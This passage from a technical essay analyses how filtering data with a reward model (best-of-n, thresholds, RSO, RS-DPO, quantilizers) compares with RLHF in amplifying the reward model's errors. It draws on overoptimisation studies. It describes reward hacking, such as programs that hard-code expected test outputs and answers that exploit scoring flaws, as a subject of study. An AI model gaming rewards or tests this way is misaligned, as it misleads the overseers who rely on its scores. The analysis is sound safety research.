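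Choosing one of twenty candidates conveys at most $\log_2 20$, or 4.3, bits of information from the reward model. The 10,000 choices in the medical example convey at most about 43,000 bits, or a little over five kilobytes. A threshold filter conveys at most one bit per candidate, which for 200,000 candidates is 25 kilobytes. RLHF has no such fixed limit, because every batch brings new scores. However, a low limit gives little protection against a simple flaw, such as scoring longer answers higher, because such a flaw takes very few bits to convey.

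*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* raises a difficulty for this reply. Passing preference data through a reward model can only lose information, and sampling from the language model can't add any, so RLHF can't learn more about what people want than the original comparisons contained. But it can learn more about the reward model, including how it scores answers unlike those people compared and the errors it makes on them.

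The bigger difference is that each RLHF update changes which answers the reward model will score next. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) points out that the dataset alone determines what SFT covers.

Suppose a reward model wrongly adds a point for every reassuring sentence in a medical answer. The reference model writes at least one such sentence in 10% of its answers, at least two in 1%, and each further sentence is ten times rarer. If the filter keeps whichever of twenty candidates has the most reassuring sentences, the kept answer contains at least one on 88% of questions and at least two on 18%. It contains five or more on only about one question in 5,000, so the dataset would have about two such answers. Under RLHF, a model that has learned to write one reassuring sentence will more often write two, and training will then reward it for two. It can reach five or ten by small steps, although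 the reference model almost never wrote so many.

### Hard cases

#### Weighting examples by score

Reward-weighted SFT multiplies each example's log-probability by its score, so an answer that scores 0.9 counts three times as much as one that scores 0.3, whereas a filter would only keep or drop each answer. The ratio also depends on where the scale starts, so adding 0.5 to both scores reduces it from 3 to 1.75.

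Qin and Springenberg's importance-weighted SFT is harder to classify. It gives more weight to kept examples that the current model has come to favour over the reference model. In the lever example, the trained model ends up always pulling right. A Qwen model trained this way on 1,000 reasoning examples solved 66.7% of the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, compared with 56.7% after plain SFT on the same data (a difference of three problems out of 30). The extra weight comes from the language models' probabilities, not from the scorer, so the method meets all four conditions for being filter-only. It still pushes the model further towards maximising a pass-or-fail reward than plain SFT does.

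#### Building preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains a language model on pairs of answers without reinforcement learning. Let $g(y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which is positive if training has made answer $y$ more likely than it was under the reference model and negative if training has made it less likely. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a less preferred answer $y_l$, DPO minimises

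$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Unlike in SFT, the loss can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops more.

Two methods with "rejection sampling" in their names use a reward model to build preference pairs. One is RSO, from *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). RSO samples 64 answers per prompt and selects eight using the random acceptance rule from statistical rejection sampling. The reward model then labels the better answer in each of four pairs, and the language model trains on these pairs with a loss like DPO's. RSO is not filter-only, because the reward model supplies the labels as well as choosing the data, and the answers it ranks lower directly affect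 the update. The researchers also used the reward model to choose the best saved version of each language model.

The results suggest that labelling transfers much more of the reward model's scoring to the trained model than filtering does. On a Reddit summarisation task, the training reward model scored RSO's summaries above the dataset's own 92% of the time, compared with 75% for SFT on the highest-scoring answers. With a second reward model, the figures were 82% and 69%. RSO did better on both measures, but the two reward models also differed more on RSO, by ten points rather than six. Both reward models were trained on the same human comparisons, so neither is a fully independent check.

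Liu and colleagues describe best-of-n selection as the limiting case of their rule, in which $\beta$ falls to zero and only the top answer is kept. They warn that relying so heavily on the reward model invites reward hacking. The warning is reasonable, since their reward model agreed with people on only 73% of summary comparisons and 70% of dialogue comparisons. But they also call best-of-n selection unregularised, which overlooks that it can choose only among the $n$ answers the reference model generated.

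*RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) samples sixteen answers to each prompt and considers all 120 possible pairs. It keeps the pairs whose reward scores differ by more than a threshold, then trains on them with DPO. The lowest-scoring answer can appear in up to fifteen pairs, always as the rejected answer. On two chat benchmarks, this worked better than SFT on the best answer alone, which Khaki and colleagues attribute partly to the fifteen answers that SFT leaves out. Because RS-DPO also uses those lower-scoring answers in training, it is not filter-only, even though it selects pairs with a threshold.

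#### Filtering preference data

A laboratory can instead start with pairs that people have labelled and use a reward model to remove some of them before DPO. The losing answers in the remaining pairs still affect training, but people chose which answers lost. If the laboratory filters once, it is using the reward model only as a filter.

During training, Filtered DPO has the current model answer each prompt and drops a preference pair if the reward model scores the new answer above the pair's preferred one. The score still only determines which pairs are kept, but it now depends on the updated model's answers. This fails the condition that the reward model not score the model again after it has been updated.

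#### Training on score labels

Another approach keeps every candidate and writes its score into the prompt, for example as "quality: 9". After training, users or developers put a high score in the prompt to request high-scoring answers. The loss is ordinary SFT, and the updated model's outputs don't need to be scored. But the score does more than select data, because the model trains on both high- and low-scoring answers and learns what kind of answer goes with each score.

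#### Repeating the filter

A second round samples from the model that the first round produced and scores the outputs, so the whole procedure fails the test even if each round would pass on its own. In the lever example, a second round raises the share of right pulls from 67% to 80%, and further rounds approach the reinforcement-learning optimum. Corrêa and colleagues describe several rounds of filtering and SFT as a special case of REINFORCE, and they warn that a validator's biases may accumulate across rounds. In practice the equivalence is only approximate, because each round usually takes many steps on the same samples, and after the first step the effective reward is no longer simply 0 or 1.

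#### Screening during reinforcement learning

In screening, a monitor flags some of the answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning. Developers drop the flagged answers without penalising the model and train it on the rest with a separate reward. The monitor's score only determines which answers are kept, but developers apply it to new answers from the updated model in every batch. If the monitor misses some bad answers that earn a high task reward, training makes such answers more common. Developers also have to leave flagged answers out of any group average that the algorithm subtracts from the rewards, because otherwise those answers still affect the update.

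The verdicts for all of these methods, with RLHF for comparison, are:

| Method | Score only keeps or drops | Rejected examples have no effect | No further scoring of the updated model | Frozen scorer | Filter-only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of filtering, then SFT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Importance-weighted SFT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but closer to RL |
| Reward-weighted SFT | No | Yes, if their weight is zero | Yes | Yes | No |
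| RSO | No | No | No, used to choose a version | Yes | No |
| RS-DPO | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human-labelled pairs, filtered once, then DPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Filtered DPO | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| SFT on score labels | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Several rounds of filtering | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if unchanged between rounds | Each round, but not the whole |
| Screening during reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, if left out of averages | No | Usually | No |
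| RLHF | No | No | No | Usually | No |

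## How far one round of filtering can change the data

Suppose one in 10,000 of the medical model's answers tells a patient to stop taking a prescribed drug, and the reward model wrongly gives these answers the highest scores. The laboratory's 200,000 candidates would contain about 20 of them. If the filter kept all 20, they would make up 0.2% of the 10,000 training examples, twenty times their share of the candidates. Filtering could not raise the share further, because there would be no more of these answers to keep.

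There is a cap on how common a filter can make any kind of answer. The cap depends on how strict the filter is, and it holds however bad the reward model is.

### The frequency cap

Under best-of-n selection, the filter can keep answer $y$ only if one of the $n$ candidates is $y$ and that candidate wins. All the candidates come from the same distribution, so the probability is $n$ times what it is for the first candidate alone:

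$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)=n\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\Pr(\text{candidate 1 wins}\mid\text{candidate 1 is }y)$$

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) uses this identity for scorers that only pass or fail an answer. The last factor is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and no answer can become more than $n$ times as likely as it was. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves the same limit by comparing best-of-n with picking a candidate at random. A random pick selects each candidate with probability $1/n$, and a reward model can raise that probability to at most 1. Neither argument assumes anything about the scores, so the limit holds for any reward model, even a deliberately bad one.

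The cap also applies to behaviours that many different answers have in common, such as advising a patient to stop a drug. If a fraction $b$ of the reference model's answers contain the behaviour, the probability that at least one of $n$ candidates contains it is $1-(1-b)^n$, which is at most $nb$. The fraction of kept answers that contain it cannot exceed that probability. With 16 candidates, a behaviour found in 1 in 10,000 of the reference model's answers can appear in at most 0.16% of the kept answers.

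For threshold filtering, the distribution of kept answers is simpler still. If a share $p$ of the answers to a prompt pass, then

$$\pi_{\text{kept}}(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)/p & \text{if } y \text{ passes}\\ 0 & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

If a filter accepts a fraction $p$ of answers, each answer that passes becomes exactly $1/p$ times as likely as before. A filter that accepts 5% of answers therefore has the same cap as best-of-20. A laboratory chooses $n$ in advance, but it has to run the filter to find $p$, which varies between prompts. If a threshold passes half the answers to an easy question and 1% of the answers to a hard one, a bad answer that passes on the hard question becomes 100 times as common among the kept answers to that question. When the laboratory samples both questions equally often, the hard one supplies only about 2% of the examples, so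 the bad answer remains rare in the dataset as a whole. But if the laboratory keeps sampling until every question has a passing answer, the hard question supplies as many examples as the easy one, and the bad answer is no longer diluted in this way.

Filtering can only keep answers that the model has sampled, however highly the reward model would score others. A language model gives almost any string of words some tiny probability, so few answers are strictly impossible, but rare ones are unlikely to be sampled. An answer that the model gives once in a billion draws has about a 1-in-5,000 chance of being among the 200,000 candidates.

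All of these limits are relative to the model that generated the candidates, at the temperature used for sampling. Suppose a bad answer requires the model to choose a 10% token over a 90% alternative ten times in a row. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.3, as Meta did for Llama 2, makes that answer more than 80 times as likely before any filtering. Similarly, if another model generated the candidates, the cap limits how far the data can move from that model's output distribution, which may already be far from the learner's.

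### Divergence and win rate under a threshold

The cap describes the worst case for a single answer, while KL divergence and the win rate describe the whole distribution. KL divergence measures how far the distribution of kept answers has moved from the reference model's. The win rate is the chance that a kept answer scores higher than a fresh answer from the reference model, with a tie counting as half a win. These scores come from the reward model, so a high win rate does not mean that people would prefer the kept answers.

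If a threshold keeps a fraction $p$ of answers, each kept answer becomes $1/p$ times as likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, so it equals $\log(1/p)$. The win rate is the probability that a kept answer beats a fresh one. With probability $1-p$, the fresh answer fails the threshold and loses. Otherwise both answers come from the same passing group, and each wins half the time. The win rate is therefore $(1-p)+p/2 = 1-p/2$.

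*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves both results and adds a way to estimate the divergence when $p$ is unknown. The laboratory samples until an answer passes. If that takes $M$ attempts, the estimate is $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{M-1}$, or zero if the first attempt passes. Four attempts give 1.83 nats. A single estimate is very noisy, but the average over many repetitions approaches $\log(1/p)$.

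### Divergence and win rate under best-of-n

Best-of-n takes more work, because an answer's chance of being kept depends on the competition. Beirami and colleagues start from the fact that the best of $n$ candidates scores no higher than $y$ only if all $n$ do. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that an answer from the reference model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers have the same score, then

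$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$$

Suppose a model has three possible answers, which it gives 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, in order from worst to best. Under best-of-four, the worst answer is kept only if all four candidates are that answer, so its share falls to $0.3^4$, or 0.8%. The middle answer's share becomes $0.9^4-0.3^4$, or 65%. The best answer's share rises from 10% to 34%. This 3.4-fold increase is a little under the cap of four because some sets of four candidates contain the best answer more than once.

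Ties change the formula slightly. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) shows that if the filter breaks ties at random, tied answers share their group's total probability of being kept in proportion to how often the reference model gives them. With a pass-or-fail checker, a 25% pass rate and four candidates per prompt, passing answers rise from 25% of the candidates to 68% of the kept data. The other 32% are failures, because best-of-n keeps one answer even when all four fail.

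The KL divergence has a neat upper bound:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\;\le\;\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The derivation assumes so many possible answers that the model almost never repeats one. Let $u$ be the share of the reference model's answers that score below a given answer. Filtering keeps that answer only if the other $n-1$ candidates all score lower, so the answer becomes $n\,u^{n-1}$ times as likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the kept answers, which equals $\log n$ plus $n-1$ times the average of $\log u$. Each kept answer has the highest of $n$ uniformly random values of $u$, so the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$. The divergence is therefore $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.84 nats with 16 candidates.

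Earlier papers, including Gao and colleagues' study of overoptimisation, treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues show that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a model answers heads or tails with equal probability. Heads scores 1 and tails scores 0, so best-of-n returns tails only if all $n$ samples are tails, which has probability $1/2^n$. As $n$ grows, the answer is almost always heads, and the divergence approaches its upper limit of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula, however, keeps growing with $n$ and gives 8.2 nats at $n=10{,}000$.

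The formula fails for the coin because the candidates repeat one another, and a second heads gives the filter no new option. For long answers, repeats are so rare that the formula's bound is nearly exact. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the true divergence with 16 candidates is within 0.0005 nats of the formula. For short factual questions, the gap can be large. When Beirami and colleagues asked the open model Gemma 9B for the capital of France, the formula was already far too high at around 20 candidates.

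The win rate of best-of-n against the reference model is at most $n/(n+1)$. Suppose the filter picks the best of $n$ answers and the reference model supplies one more. Without ties, each of the $n+1$ answers is equally likely to be the highest, so the reference model wins one time in $n+1$. Ties lower the filter's win rate. In the coin example, the filter almost always picks heads as $n$ grows, but the reference model also gets heads half the time. Counting each tie as half a win, the filter's win rate approaches 75% but never exceeds it.

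The table collects these limits. Its last three columns give the highest share of the kept data that a behaviour can reach, for three starting shares in the reference model's answers.

| Candidates per prompt | KL divergence, at most | Win rate, at most | From 0.01% | From 1% | From 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 80.0% | 0.04% | 3.9% | 34% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 94.1% | 0.16% | 15% | 81% |
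| 64 | 3.17 nats | 98.5% | 0.64% | 47% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 nats | 99.99% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Going from 16 candidates to 64 raises the win rate by at most about four percentage points, but it can make a rare bad behaviour four times as common. A laboratory worried about its reward model's rare mistakes therefore has a good reason to keep $n$ modest, apart from saving compute.

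### Choosing between the two rules

Best-of-16 and a threshold that keeps the top sixteenth of answers have the same frequency cap, but they reach it differently:

| | Best of 16 | Top sixteenth |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | at most 1.84 nats | 2.77 nats |
| Win rate | at most 94.1% | 96.9% |
| Change for an answer at the 95th percentile | 7.4 times as likely | 16 times as likely |
| Change for an answer at the 90th percentile | 3.3 times as likely | removed |
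| Change for a median answer | 0.0005 times as likely | removed |

The threshold gives every surviving answer the full sixteenfold increase, whereas best-of-16 gives it only to answers at the very top, so the threshold has the higher win rate for the same number of samples. Best-of-n has the higher win rate for the same divergence. A threshold that moved the data by only 1.84 nats, as best-of-16 does, would have a win rate of 92.0%. The first comparison matters more if the laboratory is short of computing power, and the second if it is more worried about disturbing the model's other abilities, since KL divergence is a proxy for that disturbance.

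A laboratory can also sample more candidates without raising the limit on how much more likely an answer can become. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes drawing $N$ candidates and choosing at random among the top $1/M$ of them. With 1,000 candidates and $M=16$, the choice is among the best 63. No answer can become more than 16 times as likely, while under best-of-1,000 it could become 1,000 times as likely. As $N$ grows, the win rate approaches $1-1/(2M)$, or 96.9% here, the same as for a threshold at the top sixteenth. The extra samples only make the estimate of where the top sixteenth begins more accurate. Sriraman and Block designed the rule for choosing which answer to show a user, but it would work equally well for choosing training data.

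### The same rare answer under RLHF

RLHF's limit works differently. Take an answer that the reference model gives once in 10,000 draws, and suppose it scores 1 while every other answer scores 0. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimum of the RLHF objective multiplies the answer's weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, relative to the others. Its probability becomes

$$\frac{0.0001\times e^{10}}{0.0001\times e^{10}+0.9999}\approx 69\%$$

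Best-of-16 would bring the same answer to 0.16%.

This comparison favours filtering because RLHF has moved much further from the reference model. The RLHF optimum is 5.7 nats away, while best-of-16 has moved the data by only about 0.003 nats, since the candidates nearly always tie on this prompt. Best-of-10,000 would raise the answer's frequency to 63% at a divergence of 5.2 nats, much like RLHF. The protection therefore comes from keeping $n$ small. Developers can get the same protection from RLHF by choosing a larger penalty. With $\beta=0.36$, the optimum gives the answer 0.16% of the time, as best-of-16 does.

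RLHF lacks a guarantee that holds when the reward model makes a large scoring error. Suppose the reward model's mistake had given the rare answer a score of 3 instead of 1. With $\beta=0.36$, the RLHF optimum would then produce it 29% of the time. Best-of-16 would still produce it only 0.16% of the time, because it uses only the ranking, and the answer already ranked first. Developers can get similar protection in RLHF by capping the score, but they have to know what range of scores is reasonable, which they don't need to know to choose $n$.

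Thresholds are less safe here. A threshold of 0.5 would reject everything except the rare answer, which would then make up all of the kept data for that prompt. The cap still holds, because $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and so $1/p$ is 10,000. If every prompt were like this, 200,000 candidates would yield only about 20 examples, and the laboratory would presumably investigate. If its software instead kept sampling until each prompt had a passing answer, the laboratory would get a full-sized dataset without that warning.

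With pass-or-fail scores, filtering and the RLHF optimum can give very similar results. Suppose 20% of a model's programs pass a test, and 5% of those cheat by hard-coding the expected output. Filtering out the failures raises the share of cheating programs from 1% to 5%. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that for each prompt, the RLHF optimum also leaves the mix among passing answers unchanged, whatever the value of $\beta$, because answers with the same score have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor. Cheating would therefore also make up about 5% of the RLHF model's answers once nearly all of them passed. The proof describes an ideal optimum for each prompt separately, but a real network shares parameters across prompts, and the paper finds that this sharing can both suppress and amplify reward hacking.

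### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a filter with this kind of cap in 2015 to make powerful AI systems safer. Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. A common theoretical model of such a system is a maximiser, which takes whichever action has the highest expected utility. If its utility function leaves out something people care about, the results can be disastrous. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

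Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. Threshold filtering with an acceptance rate of $q$ is the same procedure, with answers in place of actions and the reward model's score in place of expected utility.

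The guarantee concerns costs that the utility function misses. Let $c(a)\ge 0$ be the hidden cost of action $a$, let $\gamma$ be the base distribution and let $Q$ be the quantilizer's distribution. Since $Q(a)$ is never more than $\gamma(a)/q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q}[c(a)]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a\gamma(a)\,c(a)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\gamma}[c(a)]$$

A 0.1-quantilizer has at most ten times the expected cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a hundred times. These bounds hold even if nobody knows what the cost is or which actions incur it.

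Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. A rule that made some action more than $1/q$ times as likely would break the guarantee if all the cost were on that action. Each action's probability can therefore rise to at most $1/q$ times its original value, and expected utility is highest when the top-ranked actions are raised to that limit and the rest are given zero probability. This explains why the top-sixteenth threshold had a higher win rate than best-of-16 under the same cap.

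The guarantee is useful only if the base distribution is already acceptable, since a limit of ten times a large harm still allows a very large harm. Carey (2019) makes this assumption explicit in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. If true quality is the score minus some hidden harm, and this harm averages at most $k$ under the base distribution, then the quantilizer's expected quality is at least its average score minus $k/q$.

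Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the reference model's answers have an average score of 0.6, the top 10% average 0.9, the top 1% average 0.95, and $k$ is 0.02. Without filtering, the guaranteed quality is 0.58. Keeping the top 10% raises the guarantee to 0.70, but keeping only the top 1% lowers it to −1.05, because the average score rises by just 0.05 while the possible harm rises from 0.2 to 2. These are worst cases, and the actual loss in quality depends on where the reward model makes its errors.

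This assumption may be reasonable when people supply the base distribution. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a teacher may forget to list some possible failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. When the base distribution is a language model's own answers, a laboratory has to check the assumption. If the medical model already gives dangerous advice in 2% of its answers, a quantilizer's guarantee does not ensure that the selected answers are safe.

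### Where the cap gives little protection

Best-of-16 can raise an already common behaviour from 10% of answers to 81%. The increase is well short of sixteenfold, but it is enough to make this the model's usual behaviour.

The cap also limits only how much more common an answer can become. Suppose that half of the medical model's answers express some doubt, and that the reward model ranks all of them below every confident answer. Best-of-16 would keep a doubtful answer only when all 16 candidates expressed doubt, which happens once in 65,536 prompts. The share of confident answers would only double, and the shift from one kind to the other would account for less than 0.7 nats. This is a mild change by every measure above, yet the training data would contain almost no expressions of doubt. In Carey's theory, quantilization likewise has no guarantee if the score can underrate good actions without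 limit, as well as overrate bad ones. Imitating the base distribution is then the safest choice.

Some harms are unacceptable even in a single example. For instance, a candidate might reproduce a real patient's records, which the language model memorised from its original training text. If this happens once in 10,000 answers, an unfiltered set of 10,000 would contain one such example on average. After best-of-20 selection, a set of the same size could contain 20. That is only 0.2% of the set, but it could expose twenty times as many patients.

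Repeated choices weaken the cap much faster. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, for example, filters its agent's actions at every step. With four proposals per step, filtering can make any one action at most four times as likely, but it can make a particular ten-step sequence up to $4^{10}$, or about a million, times as likely. A sequence the agent would almost never have produced without filtering can then become common, even though each step was a fairly ordinary choice. Scoring only finished runs and keeping the best of four would restore the cap of four for the whole sequence. MIRI likewise notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

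The same multiplication applies to patterns across a dataset. Suppose the medical model writes "physician" in half of its answers and "doctor" in the other half. Without filtering, there is effectively no chance that all 10,000 training examples use the same word. If the reward model scores "physician" slightly higher whenever the answers are otherwise equal, nearly all of the examples might use it. Each example would still be within the cap, but the dataset would have a regularity that the reference model's answers lack.

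Finally, the cap applies to the kept data, not to the model trained on them, which may show a habit more strongly than the examples do. Carey used the same two steps as filter-only training in three simple games, ranking recorded human play by a flawed score to keep the top fraction, then training a network to imitate it. In all three games, reinforcement learning on the flawed score earned a high score but played badly by the true measure. The filtered imitators did better by the true measure, but they did not reliably beat a network that imitated all the recordings. Keeping the top 1% helped substantially in Hopper, a hopping-robot game, but filtering made the results somewhat worse in the other two.

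One of those two was pinball, the only one of the three games where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey points out that the guarantee applies to the filtered distribution, which the trained network only approximates. The amount of data may also have contributed, since Carey had 3,835 recordings for Hopper but only 380 for pinball, so the top 10% of pinball games was 38 recordings.

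## What selection does with the reward model's errors

Picking the highest-scoring answer favours both good answers and answers the reward model overrates. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent standard normal variables (bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. The best of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-16 selects an answer with an expected score of about 2.5. On average, half of that score is quality and half is error, even though the reward model's errors average zero across all answers.

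Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often someone who overestimated what the item was worth. Gao and colleagues give the general formula for independent normal variables with mean zero. If $V$ is quality, $X$ is error and an answer scores $s$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid V+X=s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

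If the errors spread twice as widely as quality, the fraction falls from a half to a fifth. The best of 16 candidates then has an expected score of 3.9, of which 0.8 is quality. But the fraction is always positive, so a higher score still means higher expected quality. With equal spreads, going from 16 candidates to 64 raises expected quality from 1.25 to about 1.66. Stricter filtering can do harm only if the errors are more extreme than these or related to quality.

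### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rarer more slowly than exponentially. Financial returns are a standard example. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when a filter keeps only answers that score above a threshold $t$, and $t$ keeps rising. They proved that if the errors have heavier tails than quality does, the filter eventually achieves nothing:

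$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid V+X\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V]$$

The proof assumes that quality and error are independent and that quality has a finite average. The error must be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. This means that when the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. Extreme quality must also be sufficiently rarer than extreme error, so that $t^p\Pr(V>t)/\Pr(X>t)$ goes to zero as $t$ grows for some $p>1$, where $V$ is quality and $X$ is error.

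The reason is that there are two ways to get a very high score. If quality and error are both standard normal, an answer is about ten billion times as likely to have both above 5 as to have an error above 10. Now replace the error with a heavy-tailed one that exceeds any $x\ge1$ with probability $1/x^3$. An error above 10 becomes more than 400,000 times as likely as a quality and an error both above 5. Answers that pass a high threshold therefore tend to have one huge error and ordinary quality:

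| Threshold | Share of answers kept | Average quality of kept answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 9.5% | 1.28 |
| 10 | 0.11% | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.03 |

Keeping the top tenth still works well here, but much stricter filters give worse results. The strictest filter leaves the average where it would be with no filter.

Kwa and colleagues proved the opposite for errors with light enough tails, such as normally distributed ones. If quality has no upper limit and is independent of error, the average quality of the kept answers grows without limit as the threshold rises. To see which case real reward models resemble, they examined scores from the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha. Its scores for 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The roughly normal scores are some evidence that the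 errors are light-tailed too, but nobody had measured the true quality of those answers, so the evidence comes from scores alone.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption, and substitutes for it that seem reasonable don't work. In a counterexample from the same paper, quality is standard normal, and the reward model scores answers perfectly except for middling ones, with quality between −1 and 1, to which it adds a normal error with a variance of 4. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and their tails are light. Yet nearly all the answers that pass a high threshold are middling ones with large positive errors, because those errors spread more widely than quality does. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting average quality as 0. It should be 1, because the better middling answers can pass with smaller errors, but either way average quality levels off as the filter gets stricter.

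### A flaw that 1% of answers exploit

True quality can fall much further if the reward model's largest errors are on bad answers. Suppose 1% of a language model's answers are worthless but get the highest scores because they exploit a flaw in the reward model. The other 99% have true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model ranks them perfectly.

Best-of-$n$ selects a worthwhile answer only if none of the $n$ candidates is an exploit, which has probability $0.99^n$. In that case it selects the best of $n$ evenly spread values, which averages $n/(n+1)$. The expected quality is therefore

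$$0.99^n\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}$$

| Candidates per prompt | Exploits among selected answers | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.82 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.52 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.08 |

Quality peaks at 9 or 10 candidates, which give the same result. Beyond that, the small gain from one more candidate no longer makes up for the extra risk of drawing an exploit. When exploits are rare, the best number of candidates is roughly one divided by the square root of the exploit rate, or about 100 if one answer in 10,000 is an exploit.

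A threshold can go wrong in the same way. Keeping only the top 1% of answers would leave nothing but exploits. Keeping the top 5% would still include all the exploits, which would make up 20% of the kept data, and the average quality would be 0.78. Keeping the top 14% would give the highest average quality, 0.87.

An ordinary accuracy test would do little to reveal the problem. This reward model picks the better answer in 98% of random pairs, because it errs only when exactly one answer in the pair is an exploit. The average score of the selected data also rises with every increase in $n$, so only an independent check would reveal the decline.

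### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in 2022. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs as the better one. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score, using either best-of-$n$ or reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked the gold score.

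In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, these curves fitted the gains in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ by method and reward model, and this $\beta$ is not the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how fast the proxy's errors offset that improvement. The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola that peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With made-up values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak would come at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 candidates. Best-of-16 would achieve about four fifths of the peak gain.

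Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates and then used it to predict results for up to 60,000. The prediction held, which is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using a larger language model to write the answers hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

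Best-of-$n$ used far less KL divergence than reinforcement learning to reach a given improvement, and also to reach a given amount of overoptimisation. Its divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$, whereas under reinforcement learning it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods optimise. A filtered dataset two nats from the reference model may exploit the reward model more than an RLHF model at the same distance does.

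Comparing the methods at the same proxy score instead gave similar gold scores, though reinforcement learning did somewhat worse at first and reached a higher peak. This counts against the idea that filtering chooses safer high-scoring answers than RLHF does. A modest filter seems safer mainly because it doesn't push the proxy score very high. With 10 to 30 candidates per prompt, as Meta used for Llama 3, selection moves the data at most 1.4 to 2.4 nats, while the best-of-$n$ experiments went to about 10 nats.

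The gold reward model is only a stand-in for people, and the proxies came from the same family of models. Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-$n$ part with a much stronger gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached with up to 8,192 candidates. This peak grew very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Growth with the logarithm itself fits almost as well, since the two formulas explained 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to the number of comparisons or its square root.

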